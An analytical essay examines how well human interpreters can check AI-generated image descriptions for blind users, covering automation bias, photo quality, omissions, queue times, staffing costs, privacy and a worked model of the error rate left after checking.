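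An older study found that people wrote worse alt text when they started from an automatic draft. In *Designing Tools for High-Quality Alt Text Authoring*, Mack, Cutrell and colleagues (2021) asked 12 Microsoft employees to describe images, mostly from their own slides, in a copy of PowerPoint's alt text box. The box was empty at first and later contained PowerPoint's automatic description. The texts written from the automatic description scored significantly lower than those written from scratch, though tiredness may have contributed because everyone started with the empty box. The employees still preferred to see the automatic text, even though they knew it was often wrong, and some seemed to treat it as the standard to aim for.

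The two studies' results are more compatible than they appear. Mack and colleagues' participants knew their own slides, and the software of the time gave them poor drafts, such as "a screenshot of a cell phone". Raees and colleagues' participants knew less about the figures than ChatGPT could provide. If people mostly keep what the AI gives them, their work will get better or worse depending on the quality of the draft. That is a serious weakness in a checker, whose main purpose is to catch bad drafts.

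### Looking at the photo

A human checker may be unable to read the user's photo. *Challenges for Blind and Vision Impaired Users of a Visual Question Answering Tool* (Davis, Xie and Gurari, 2019) examined 265 photos of medicine packaging that people had sent to VizWiz. It classed only 46% of the photos as legible. Only 40% made it clear what information the user wanted, and 6% contained complete information.

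A legible photo may not show what the user needs to know. If a user wants to know the dose of a medicine but photographs the front of the box when the dose is on the back, the checker can't answer the question. *Quality of images showing medication packaging from individuals with vision impairments* (2020) reports that only 5% of the photos contained enough to answer the user's question definitively. This figure may exaggerate the problem, because 134 of the 265 photos came without a question. Phone cameras have also improved since VizWiz appeared in 2010, though a better camera doesn't help if the user photographs the wrong side.

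An interpreter who has just read "200 mg" in the AI's description may think she sees a 2 in a blurred digit that she would otherwise have called illegible, and so not ask for another photo. None of these studies tested for this effect. It would be especially harmful because the user would take her guess as confirmation.

People also disagree about which photos are clear enough to recognise. Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, had five crowd workers caption each of 39,181 VizWiz photos. Workers could flag a photo if it was too poor to recognise anything. For 68.5% of the photos, nobody did, for 2.2% all five did, and for the other 29.3% the workers disagreed.

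Based on these figures, two workers picked at random would disagree about roughly one photo in seven. Some workers who wrote a caption may have been guessing, and some who pressed the button may have done so to avoid writing a caption of at least eight words. Trained interpreters would probably disagree less often, but a user whose photo goes to only one of them can't know whether another would have given the same answer.

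### Comparing the answer with the photo

If the photo is clear, the interpreter can check each claim in the AI's answer against the label. But nothing in the answer directs her to the asthma warning it left out, so she will notice the omission only if she reads the box herself and considers what else the man might need to know.

In an early caption-correction experiment, people seldom added anything. Ling and Fidler (2017), in *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback*, showed crowd workers 9,000 model-generated captions, and the workers marked 5,150 as containing errors. Other workers then corrected 4,174 of these. They replaced something in 2,999 cases, removed something in 841, and added something missing in only 334, or 8%.

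A one-sentence caption leaves out most of any picture, and the workers weren't writing for a particular reader who might need the rest, so the omissions don't mean they overlooked thousands of important details. The interpreter is writing for a particular reader, and she can tell what he needs as long as she reads his question.

People can still have many questions after reading a corrected caption. Salisbury, Kamar and Morris (2017), in *Toward Scalable Social Alt Text*, used 85 tweets with pictures. They paid crowd workers five cents each to improve an automatic caption so that it would explain the picture to a blind person. Other sighted workers, who were not shown the picture, stood in for blind users and questioned a partner who could see it. The stand-ins who had read a corrected caption sent 429 messages. They asked for more detail about something in 16% of them, where the picture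 was taken in 15%, who was in it in 9%, and whether the caption was correct in only 7%.

The instructions required the stand-ins to ask something, so the number of messages is weak evidence. But the messages' content shows that workers told to write for a blind reader often left out basic facts such as the location.

A checklist can reduce omissions. Mack and colleagues got better descriptions with alt text boxes that prompted the writer to cover a photo's subject, action, setting and anything else the reader should know. Salisbury and colleagues turned the most common questions from their conversations into a fixed set, which worked well and cost less than a live conversation. *FigurA11y* (2024) describes software that drafts alt text for a scientific figure and then suggests revisions to the author. For medicines, an interpreter's checklist might include the name, strength, dose, warnings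 and expiry date, so she would look for a warning even if the AI hadn't mentioned one.

### Finding errors that are rare

If the photos are clear, an interpreter may check dozens of correct descriptions before she sees a wrong one. In laboratory studies of visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage X-rays, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. A checker who has just approved 60 descriptions in a row is probably also more likely to miss an error, though none of the correction studies tested this.

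How often a checker sees errors depends on who chooses the descriptions to check. If users send only the descriptions they doubt, many will be wrong, as Hong and Kacorri's grocery experiment suggests, and the checker will learn to expect mistakes. If a rule sends every medicine label, most descriptions will be correct, so checking more of them could make each check less reliable.

A service can test its checkers by hiding known errors among the descriptions they check. Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022) did something similar in *ECCV Caption*, where 970 crowd workers judged whether 43,200 captions matched the images paired with them. Each batch of 20 pairs included one known match and one known mismatch. If a worker got either wrong, the researchers inspected the batch themselves.

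This method identifies people who aren't paying attention, but it wouldn't show whether attentive people can spot a wrong digit. The mismatched captions came from other images at random, so anyone who looked would have seen the problem. Mismatches were also common, since the workers accepted only about half of the pairs. To measure how often interpreters catch errors, a service would have to plant the kind that AIs make, such as "200 mg" for "400 mg" in an otherwise correct answer. It could use old photos, so that no user would be waiting. It could plant errors in one description out of ten, and later in one out of a hundred, to find out whether its interpreters miss a larger share when errors are rare.

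### Approving or rewriting

Finally, the interpreter has to decide whether the answer is good enough, and her standards may differ from the user's. Mack and colleagues showed descriptions to six employees who used screen readers, five blind and one with low vision. The sighted researchers often accepted automatic descriptions that these users found unacceptable.

The screen reader users also disagreed with each other. For a photo of a woman drinking coffee, three preferred a long description that mentioned her hair, glasses and green sweater, and two preferred a short phrase. One complained of hearing too much about colour. Two researchers who scored the descriptions on the same four-point scale disagreed on 30% of them. An interpreter who can settle whether a tablet is 200 or 400 mg may have no single right answer for how much of a holiday photo to describe.

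A checker who doesn't know the user's question can approve a description that is accurate but useless. Gurari and colleagues had five crowd workers caption each photo for blind readers, and compared the captions with 24,842 questions that blind people had asked about the same photos. At least one of the five captions contained the answer in only 33% of cases. The true share may be higher, because the software looked for the exact words and the workers had been told to summarise any text in the photo instead of copying it out. Even so, the captions often left out what the blind person wanted to know. Aira Verify reduces this problem by sending the interpreter the user's messages.

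Corrections can introduce errors or leave old ones in place. One of Ling and Fidler's captions said a horse was standing in a barn in a field. A worker replaced "barn" with "fence", which left the horse standing "in a fence". Another worker changed a man swinging a baseball bat to a man playing baseball, which fixed the caption by making it less specific. Some captions still contained errors after correction. The researchers paid for only one correction per caption, though workers made 2.2 on average. Some workers couldn't find anything wrong with the caption they were assigned to correct, either because they had missed an error or because the person who marked the caption had been too strict.

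An error in one part of a description often makes another part wrong too, so the interpreter needs to reread the whole answer after changing any of it. In the ibuprofen example, the interpreter might change "200 mg" to "400 mg" but leave "one or two tablets" unchanged. The man could still take twice the dose the box allows, and he would now believe a person had confirmed it.

She should also tell the man what she changed. He has already heard the AI's version, and Salisbury and colleagues found that a wrong caption could keep misleading people even after they had talked freely with someone who could see the picture. The sighted partners in that experiment had been told to answer questions without giving a full description, so a false belief could survive because nobody asked about it. An interpreter doesn't have that restriction. Saying "The tablets are 400 mg, so take one, not two" corrects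 the mistake more clearly than a new description, which the man would have to compare with the old one from memory.

The wording of a description doesn't reveal whether a person has checked it. Raees and colleagues asked their experts to guess whether a human, an AI or both had written each text. The experts were right in 40 of 132 cases, slightly fewer than expected from random guessing. They thought an AI had written 28 of the 66 texts that staff had written alone.

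### What a person can add

The participants in these correction studies were crowd workers, office staff and people from disability services, not trained visual interpreters, who may well do better. Salisbury and colleagues found that even crowd workers' help increased satisfaction, whether the workers answered questions directly or corrected the automatic captions.

Garg and colleagues' product test gives some idea of how much a careful person can recover from a bad photo. The researchers identified what was in all 284 of the flawed photos that GPT-4.1 got wrong, but they had online pictures and a second researcher to help them. A single interpreter answering a waiting user can't be as thorough.

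On a live call, an interpreter can also ask for another angle. Guided Vision now offers some of this help, but an interpreter knows what she is looking for. If the caller wants to know how many tablets to take, the interpreter can ask him to find the panel with the dose and keep directing him until she has read it.

She can also ask him why he needs the answer. If he mentions that he has asthma, the warning matters more than the strength, so she can read the warning out and suggest that he call a pharmacist. A model could ask the same question, but the models tested on live or recorded video were weak at volunteering information, as the low scores for hazard warnings in *VIABench* showed. Interpreters have not taken the same tests, so nobody knows how large their advantage is.

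Some information isn't in the image, and only someone who knows the subject can supply it. *ArtInsight* (Chheda-Kothary, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents an app that describes children's drawings to blind and low-vision relatives. The child can record an explanation of the drawing, which the app uses to revise its description. A professional interpreter could confirm that a drawing contains a brown shape with four legs, but the child knows whether it is the family's dog or a horse.

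### Describing the image before reading the draft

The interpreter could avoid much of the automation bias by looking at the photo before she reads the AI's answer. The app would show her the ibuprofen box and the man's question, and she would type "400 mg, one tablet". The app would show her the AI's answer, "200 mg, one or two", only after she had typed her own, so it could not have influenced how she read the box.

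This order also helps catch omissions. An interpreter who starts from the box might mention the asthma warning, and comparing her answer with the AI's would then show that the AI had left it out. The omission would go unnoticed if she overlooked the warning too. Her answer would also not be fully independent of the AI's, because both come from the same photo. If glare covers part of the 4, she and the AI could both read it as a 1.

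Longer descriptions are much harder to compare. Two people can describe a holiday photo accurately and mention mostly different things, so a comparison would produce many differences that aren't errors, and someone would have to examine each difference. Crowd workers in Chun and colleagues' study judged that about 3% of captions other people had written didn't match their images. Writing a full description also takes more work than reading one.

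The person also has to understand the image. Mack and colleagues' participants wrote better descriptions when they started without an AI draft, but they were mostly describing their own slides. In Raees and colleagues' study, participants wrote worse descriptions without a draft because many of them didn't understand the figures. An editor who knows no chemistry would gain little from describing a molecule before reading the AI's description, and would do better to ask a chemist to review the AI's text.

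None of these studies had people describe an image first and then compare their version with an AI's. This method looks most promising for short factual answers, such as a dose, a price or an expiry date, because the interpreter types only a few words and any difference is easy to see. If the two answers differ, she should look at the photo again before replying, in case she misread it.

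## Waiting time, staffing and privacy

If the interpreter looks at the ibuprofen box a second time, the man waits a few seconds longer, probably far less time than he spent getting a readable photo. The check also takes staff time that Aira has to pay for, and it shows a stranger what medicine he takes. Each of these gives somebody a reason to skip the check. Reported waits for a person's answer about a photo mostly range from about half a minute to a little over two minutes. That is short enough for a letter but much too long for a moving camera view. A service that checked every description would also need a very large staff.

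### Where the time goes

To get a checked answer, the user takes a usable photo and waits for the AI's description. The user then waits for a free interpreter, who compares the description with the photo and replies.

Garg and colleagues asked their 86 respondents how long they needed to get the product information they wanted from the AI tool they used most. Up to a minute was enough for 24 of them, while 41 said two to four minutes and 17 said five to nine. Most needed two or three photos, and nearly half of those who answered a further question said that taking a good photo took longer than anything else. These are respondents' own estimates, and they don't include time for a person to check the AI's description.

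The AI usually answers within seconds. The tester on AppleVis reported that Aira Verify took around 30 seconds, including the queue and the interpreter's reading, but said it could take longer because a person was doing the work. Her figure is one person's experience from April 2024, during the test phase, when the service probably had few users.

The wait also depends on how many people are calling. Jenine Stanley, one of two Aira employees Enger interviewed in *The Aira App*, said that interpreters verify descriptions between calls. A request sent at a busy hour may therefore have to wait until an interpreter finishes a call, even if the check itself is quick.

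Waiting half a minute adds little to three minutes of photographing. An unreadable photo adds much more time, because the user waits in the queue and then has to repeat the slowest step. VizWiz users with a badly framed photo had to take another and record the question again, so Zhong, Thiha and colleagues (2012), in *Using Real-time Feedback to Improve Visual Question Answering*, added live feedback from crowd workers.

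### Times from crowd services

Researchers have timed crowd services more carefully, though mostly for tasks other than checking AI descriptions. Bigham, Jayant and colleagues (2010) gave their app, *VizWiz*, to 11 blind iPhone users for a week, then ran a one-day trial with three of them and a standing pool of about eight paid workers. Gleason, Pavel and colleagues (2020) built *Twitter A11y*, a browser extension that tried several automatic ways of describing a picture and asked a crowd worker only if they all failed. Salisbury and colleagues timed workers who answered prepared questions about pictures in tweets, and pairs of workers who discussed a picture in a live chat.

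| Source | What the person did | Average time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppleVis | Checked an AI description | About 30 seconds | One tester's report |
| Bigham and colleagues, first trial | Answered a question about a photo | 133 seconds to the first answer | 82 questions |
| Bigham and colleagues, standing pool | Answered a question about a photo | 27 seconds | 15 questions |
| Gleason and colleagues | Wrote a description | About 2 minutes | A week's use by 10 people, as reported in a third-party summary |
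| Salisbury and colleagues, prepared questions | Answered one question about a picture | 1 minute | 2,040 answers |
| Salisbury and colleagues, live chat | Answered a partner's questions | 8 minutes for the whole task | 255 conversations |

The AppleVis figure is the only one for checking an AI description, and it has the weakest evidence. Salisbury and colleagues also had workers correct AI captions, but did not report how long a correction took.

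In the first VizWiz trial, finding a worker took up most of the wait, even though the app began recruiting as soon as the user started taking a photo. Workers spent an average of only 36 seconds on a question. Users waited an average of 106 seconds for an answer if the photo contained it, and 170 seconds to learn that it didn't and that they had to start again.

The standing pool cut the wait to 27 seconds because the workers were already there, but it cost $4.67 an hour. If it cost that much throughout the 24-hour trial, the 15 questions cost about $7.50 each, compared with seven cents in the first trial. Bigham and colleagues put the pool's output at 700 answers an hour. If the service had been busy enough for all of those answers to go to waiting users, at three per question, each question would have cost about two cents.

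A second opinion takes longer and may still leave the user unsure. One VizWiz user photographed an oven and asked what temperature it was set to. After 69 seconds a worker said it looked like 425 degrees, after 84 seconds another said 400, and after 122 seconds a third said 450. Every question in the trial had received a correct answer by the third reply, but a user given three different temperatures can't tell which is correct.

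### How waiting changes behaviour

Users told Bigham and colleagues that they mostly just waited for an answer, though several wanted the phone to notify them so that they could do something else in the meantime. A notification makes a two-minute delay much easier to bear when the user can put the task aside, such as sorting the post, but it doesn't help someone who is cooking with a hot pan and can't leave it.

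Users may also prefer a quick description to a good one. In Gleason and colleagues' evaluation, 62.5% of the crowd's descriptions received the top rating, "Great", compared with 14.3% of the software's scene descriptions. According to the third-party summary, participants valued the crowd's accuracy but criticised the two-minute wait. They liked the scene descriptions partly because they arrived in about 2.5 seconds. Preferring speed makes sense on Twitter, where a poor description of a photo of a meal does no harm, but the same people might wait longer for a description of a medicine.

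An app could play the AI's answer immediately and send the interpreter's correction afterwards, which would work for a picture on social media. But the man with the ibuprofen could swallow two tablets before he heard that he should take one, so the app should withhold the dose until the interpreter replies. It should also tell him why he is waiting, or he may open another app that gives him an unchecked answer at once.

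Users can also retry an automatic tool instead of asking a person. Bigham and colleagues noted that automatic tools often failed, but quickly enough that users could try again. In the half minute a human check takes, a user can now ask an AI the same question in several ways. This takes up nobody else's time, but it won't expose a mistake the model makes consistently.

### When the camera is moving

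An interpreter who opens a photo of a letter after two minutes sees the same image the AI described, and the letter's text has not changed. With a live camera view, the scene may have changed before the interpreter can reply. Someone walking at an ordinary 1.3 metres a second covers nearly 40 metres in 30 seconds, so if they ask whether the path ahead is clear, they will have walked it by the time the interpreter confirms.

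Delay also causes trouble indoors. When Gemini describes the oregano as a little to the left, the direction is correct only while the phone points the same way. The app could save that frame and send it to an interpreter, who could confirm that the jar contains oregano. That would still be true half a minute later, but the direction might be wrong by then because the phone could have moved.

Bigham and colleagues built LocateIt, an extension to VizWiz that used this difference. The user photographed a shelf from a distance and asked for a particular cereal, and a sighted person outlined the box in the photo. The phone then compared the colours in the camera view with those of the outlined box and guided the user towards it with clicks. The sighted person had to answer only once, about an object that stayed in place while the user moved.

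Seven blind and low-vision participants tried LocateIt three times each, with the researchers playing the sighted helper and replying in about 10 seconds. Participants took 92 seconds on average, about as long as with a talking barcode scanner (86 seconds). But they picked the right box first in only 12 of the 21 attempts, while they always found it with the scanner. Participants had followed the clicks to the right part of the shelves, so the mistakes probably came from the software's colour matching.

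For fast-changing scenes, the human verifier has to be watching already, as interpreters were in Aira's trial with Google DeepMind. This removes the queue but occupies an interpreter for the entire session, including long stretches when the AI makes no mistakes. At VizWiz's average of 36 seconds a question, an interpreter could check about 17 photos instead of supervising one ten-minute session.

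### How many checkers it would take

Semafor reported in May 2026 that Aira employed a few hundred interpreters and was still struggling to find qualified people. The interpreters also answer calls, so they can spend only part of their time checking descriptions.

Suppose a service produces 100,000 descriptions a day (an invented volume, not Aira's) and has a person check every one. If each check takes 36 seconds, checking takes 1,000 hours a day. An interpreter who spends six hours of an eight-hour shift on checks can do 600, so the service needs 167 interpreters at work each day. Because the service runs seven days a week and each interpreter works five, it must employ about 233.

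Checking 100,000 descriptions a day could therefore occupy an entire workforce of roughly Aira's size. A million a day would need more than 2,300 people. If a routing rule sent only one description in ten to a person, 24 people could handle a daily volume of 100,000. The estimate of 36 seconds per check is optimistic, because VizWiz workers gave short answers to single questions. If a long AI description took two minutes to check, the service would need about 780 people to check all 100,000.

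At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, each 36-second check would cost about 27 cents, including the time between checks. In 2010, VizWiz's first users said they would pay a little over $5 a month on average, enough for about 19 checks. People may value the help more now. But about half of the BLV description users in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey used these tools at least daily, and 19 checks a month would not cover one description a day.

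These staffing figures also assume a steady flow of work, whereas requests come in bursts. For a single checker with requests arriving at random, a standard formula gives the average time in the queue:

average wait = time per check × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

Assuming that checks average 36 seconds but vary widely in length, the average wait for a single checker is 36 seconds if she spends half her time checking, but almost five and a half minutes if she spends 90% of it checking. If ten checkers share a queue and are each busy 90% of the time, the average wait is only about 24 seconds. Large teams can therefore answer quickly without much idle time. A small team of specialists, such as people who can check chemistry diagrams, would have to be idle for more of the day to answer as quickly.

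Aira's interpreters verify descriptions between calls, using some of the time they would otherwise spend waiting. This may help explain why Aira can offer Verify free of charge. It works as long as there are few verification requests compared with calls. Aira told Semafor that AI costs less than human interpreters, and that the company planned to lower its prices but not to replace its interpreters. If lower prices bring in more users and the number of interpreters stays the same, the interpreters will be able to check a smaller share of the descriptions.

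Alt text is cheaper to check per reader than a description of someone's own photo, because one check serves everyone who reads it, while checking the photo of the ibuprofen box helps only the man who took it. Salisbury and colleagues paid $1.20 per picture to have three workers answer each of eight prepared questions. If a thousand blind people read the resulting description, that is about a tenth of a cent per reader.

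### Who gets to see the picture

Users also have to decide who may see a photo. Hanuschock and Silverman report that 60% of the survey's description users would rather have an AI than a human reader for sensitive information, provided the tool did not save or share the images. If the tool shared them with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users and 28% of nondisabled users preferred the AI. Some of the rest may have had no preference rather than preferring a person. The drop shows that people considered what would happen to the image as well as who would read it.

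Garg and colleagues' survey fits this pattern. Respondents who preferred AI alone for personal privacy were often embarrassed to discuss personal matters with a real person. One respondent wrote, "If I ask a human, someone will know." When data privacy mattered most, 40 of the 86 respondents leaned towards human help. One pointed out that a person can pass information to only so many people, whereas with AI "more companies can access your data". Another called the choice between a service that stores the photo and "a person who could be copying down my information" a catch-22.

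With Aira Verify, the user takes both privacy risks, because the AI processes the photo and then an interpreter sees it. Users who chose the AI to keep other people from seeing the photo lose that privacy when they ask for a check. If they trust people more than technology companies, they would do better to call an interpreter without using the AI.

A blind woman who photographs a home pregnancy test has good reason to want a person to check the AI's description. One of Garg and colleagues' respondents reported that an AI had mistaken a pregnancy test for a pen, and the result may depend on a faint line that she can't feel. But if she sends the photo to an interpreter, a stranger will know the result before she does. COVID tests, which Stanley urged Aira's users to have a person verify, raise the same problem in a milder form. Tax forms and bank statements raise it too, because a wrong figure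 can be costly, but having someone check it reveals what the user earns or owes.

Stanley told Enger that interpreters sign confidentiality agreements and can read health and banking information that a user might not want to show a volunteer or relative. This is the company's own account. Such an agreement may make a leak less likely, but it doesn't prevent the embarrassment of being seen. Aira may also share images sent for verification with its AI partners. It has promised to withhold sensitive sessions, but users depend on it to recognise them.

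Blind users may not know everything they are sharing. A photo of a can on the kitchen table may also show a bank letter behind it. Stanley said new callers often worry that the interpreter will see a messy house. An app could show the interpreter only the label, but cropping the photo might remove a warning on the next panel. The interpreter then couldn't notice that the AI had left out the warning.

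Hanuschock and Silverman recommend AI tools that run on the user's own device. These would keep the photo away from the company, as the 60% wanted, but may be less accurate. The two downloadable models in Garg and colleagues' test did badly on flawed photos and were far too large for a phone. Newer small models may do better. If they don't, users who keep a photo of a medical letter on their phone for privacy will have a greater need for a person to check the description.

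Some people care more about accuracy than privacy. One survey respondent assumed that everyone's data was "out there anyway" and complained mainly about hallucinations. For such a user, the main drawback of a human check is the wait.

Salisbury and colleagues warn that crowd work may raise privacy concerns when people post photos only for their friends, and suggest finding helpers within the user's social network instead. A friend who can already see a holiday photo learns nothing new by checking its description, but the user might well prefer a stranger to check a photo of a pregnancy test.

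The sender of printed papers can sometimes spare the recipient from having to show the papers to an AI or a person. One survey respondent gave tax forms to an AI, but could have read them without help if the forms had worked with a screen reader.

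## How much error is left after checking

Users wait for an interpreter and let her see their photos because they want fewer wrong answers. The remaining error rate is the share of descriptions that are still wrong when the user acts on them, after any checking. It depends partly on how good the interpreter is, but more on which descriptions she sees. Suppose the AI gets a quarter of its descriptions wrong and the interpreter notices nine errors in ten. With reasonable guesses for the other inputs, the remaining error rate is about 14% if users choose what to send her and about 4% if she sees everything.

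### The calculation

The estimate needs six numbers. Three have some basis in experiments and three are assumptions.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Base error rate | 0.25 | Measured: GPT-4.1 on blind people's flawed product photos |
| s | Chance that a wrong description goes to a checker | 0.5 | Borrowed: blind users noticed about half of an app's errors |
| d | Detection rate | 0.9 | Assumed |
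| c | Chance that the checker's correction is right | 0.95 | Assumed |
| q | Chance that a correct description goes to a checker | 0.1 | Estimated from the same experiment as s |
| f | Chance that the checker spoils a correct description | 0.01 | Assumed |

A wrong description becomes right only if the user sends it, the checker notices the error and her correction is right. The chance of all three is s·d·c, so the chance that it stays wrong is 1 − s·d·c. A correct description becomes wrong only if the user sends it and the checker spoils it, for instance by misreading a blurred 400 as 100. The chance of that is q·f. Since a share p of descriptions start out wrong and 1 − p start out right, the remaining error rate R is

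R = p(1 − s·d·c) + (1 − p)·q·f

With the values in the table, R = 0.25 × (1 − 0.4275) + 0.75 × 0.001, or about 14.4%. If every description goes to a checker, s and q are both 1, and R falls to about 4.4%. The remaining errors have different sources in the two cases.

| Out of 10,000 descriptions | User chooses | Everything sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and never sent | 1,250 | 0 |
| Wrong, sent and approved | 125 | 250 |
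| Wrong, noticed but badly corrected | 56 | 113 |
| Correct until the checker spoiled them | 8 | 75 |
| Wrong at the end | 1,439 (14.4%) | 438 (4.4%) |

When users choose which descriptions to have checked, 87% of the remaining errors are in descriptions that no interpreter saw. Even if interpreters fixed every error in the descriptions they checked, R would fall only from 14.4% to 12.5%. Training interpreters better would therefore do little compared with sending them more of the wrong descriptions. But sending every description would take 10,000 checks, and the users in this example ask for only 2,000.

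Checking every description can also leave more errors than letting the user choose which ones to check. On clean photos, where GPT-4.1 was wrong only 1.5% of the time, R (the error rate left after checking) is 1.0% if the user chooses and 1.2% if everything goes to a checker. The checker corrects most of the few wrong descriptions but introduces errors into nearly 1% of the far more numerous correct ones. If that rate were one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, checking everything would bring R down to 0.3%. Whether to check everything on clean photos therefore depends on f, the rate at which checkers make correct descriptions wrong, which nobody has measured.

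### How solid the inputs are

The value of p comes from a test on stored photos, but a study of everyday use found a similar error rate. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), blind and low-vision people kept a diary of their use of an AI description app. Of the app's 549 answers to their follow-up questions, 122 (22.2%) contained false information. Roughly another fifth were neither correct nor false. If those count as errors too, p is about 0.4, and R is about 23% when users choose what to send.

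The value of s, the share of wrong descriptions that users send to a person, is probably too high. Hong and Kacorri asked participants in the grocery experiment to judge every label, and people can notice an error without sending it to anyone. Most of Garg and colleagues' respondents rarely asked a person to check. If users sent only one wrong description in ten, R, the share of descriptions still wrong after checking, would be about 23%, only slightly below the 25% without any checking.

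The grocery experiment also gives a range for q. Participants rejected about 4% of the correct labels, and either rejected or were unsure about 13%. The example's value of 0.1 assumes that people send some of the descriptions they are unsure about.

There is no good evidence from blind people's photos for d, c or f, and 0.9 may be too high for d. The p of 0.25 applies to flawed photos, and a flaw that leads the model to make an error can also lead the checker to miss it. If she noticed only 60% of the errors on such photos, R would be 11.5% even if every description were sent to her. But users tend to notice and send the more obvious errors, which a checker would easily catch, so d may be higher for descriptions that users choose than for those a rule sends. The formula doesn't show such differences because it uses a single average for each input.

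### What an approval means

A user who hears that an interpreter has approved a description wants to know how likely it is to be wrong anyway. That chance is

p·s·(1 − d) ÷ [p·s·(1 − d) + (1 − p)·q·(1 − f)]

The numerator counts the wrong descriptions that the checker approves, and the denominator counts all her approvals. When users choose which descriptions to send her, they send 1,250 wrong ones and 750 correct ones. She approves 125 of the wrong ones and about 743 of the correct ones, so 14.4% of her approvals are wrong. (This equals R only by coincidence.) If she checks every description, she approves 250 wrong ones and 7,425 correct ones, so only 3.3% of her approvals are wrong.

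The checker is equally careful in both cases, but her approvals are less reliable in the first because users send her mostly descriptions they doubt, and 62.5% of those she receives are wrong. Of the ones she approves, 14.4% are wrong. That is a real improvement, but it makes them only about as reliable as the 8,000 descriptions that users believed and never sent, of which 15.6% are wrong.

When users choose which descriptions to send for checking, revised descriptions are more reliable than approved ones. About 5.6% of the revised descriptions are wrong, well under half the rate for approvals. Users might expect the opposite, since a revision suggests that something went wrong. When users send every description, approved ones are more reliable, because a larger share of the revisions are to descriptions that were already correct. A service that reported one accuracy figure for "verified"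 descriptions would hide this difference, and the figure would change if users began sending different descriptions.

### Adding a second checker

A second interpreter could catch some of the missed errors by checking everything the first one approved. If each misses 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. When everything is sent for checking, that would cut the 250 wrong approvals to 25.

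When some photos are harder than others, two interpreters miss more of the same errors than they would by chance. Suppose 2,500 descriptions are wrong. Of these, 2,000 are of easy photos, on which any interpreter misses 2.5% of errors, and 500 are of hard photos, on which any interpreter misses 40%. The first interpreter misses 50 errors on the easy photos and 200 on the hard ones, or 10% overall. The second misses about one of those 50 and 80 of those 200. About 81 wrong descriptions therefore get past both, more than three times the 25 predicted by multiplying their 10% miss rates.

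Neither interpreter influences the other in this example. The chance that both miss an error is the average, over all the photos, of the squared miss rate:

chance that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across photos

The average accounts for the 1%. The variance, which would be zero only if every photo were equally hard, adds another 2.25 percentage points. A third interpreter would still miss 32 of the errors on hard photos. Asking the user for another photo would probably help more, since the difficulty lies in the photo. The second interpreter might also introduce errors when checking 7,425 correct descriptions. With those new errors and bad corrections included, 7,675 extra checks reduce R only from 4.4% to 3.5%.

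The same problem occurs among real people in double reading of mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. According to *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, one radiologist found 63.9% of cancers on average, and two found 68.6%. If their misses had been unrelated, two would have found 87%. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because some cancers don't show on the image, just as some doses aren't legible in the photo. It also mattered who the second reader was. The two radiologists, out of eight, who specialised in breast imaging found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught.

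A human check may improve results less when the first reader is an AI than when it is another person. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists made the final decision after seeing the result of a first reading. When the first reader was a radiologist, the share of cancers found rose from an average of 84.3% to 90.7%. When it was an AI, the share rose from 83.6% to 85.2%. Chance may explain part of the gap, because the uncertainty is large (the AI's 83.6% could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 91%). The second readers dismissed many of the AI's false alarms but were less good at finding the cancers it had missed. Someone checking image descriptions faces a similar imbalance between removing false claims and finding omissions.

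Hospital nurses often have a colleague check a medicine before they give it. A study cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one checker and 2.12 with two, a drop of 29%. The researchers doubted that so small an effect mattered clinically. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, suggests why the drop might be small. In one observational study, nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, what the first nurse said or did influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. A second interpreter who can see that a colleague has already written "OK" could be influenced in the same way, so she should get the photo and the user's question without the verdict.

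A service might use more AI models as extra checkers, since they cost less than people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such a panel adds. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. To count how many independent votes they were worth, Kohli used the formula

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)·φ]

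where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, though unrelated errors would have made that about 0.02%.

Ten human votes on such questions were equivalent to between four and six independent votes. People shared fewer errors than the models did, but their errors were still far from independent. Some of that overlap comes from sentences with no clear right answer, which is less of a problem when checking a printed dose. In the photo example, the two interpreters' misses have a correlation of 0.25, so together they are equivalent to 1.6 independent checkers.

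### Published end-to-end figures

No published figure shows how often descriptions are still wrong after an Aira Verify check. Aira does not publish its rates of errors, corrections or approvals, and nobody appears to have tested the service independently. The same is true of other services that combine AI descriptions with human checks for blind users.

The closest end-to-end measurement comes from dictated medical notes. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes from two American health systems through three stages. Software transcribed the doctor's speech, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and counted the differences.

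| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors, in total | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, close to the 0.9 assumed for d. The doctors removed only 49% of those that were left. At the transcriptionists' rate, they would have left about four errors instead of 21. The doctors may have read quickly, or the errors the transcriptionists missed may have been harder to find. Both explanations would also apply to a second interpreter.

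In one error that survived checking, the doctor had dictated a dose of oxycodone, a strong painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software left out "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. Missing words made up 35% of all errors in the software's drafts and 41% in the signed notes, so people were slightly worse at catching omissions than other errors.

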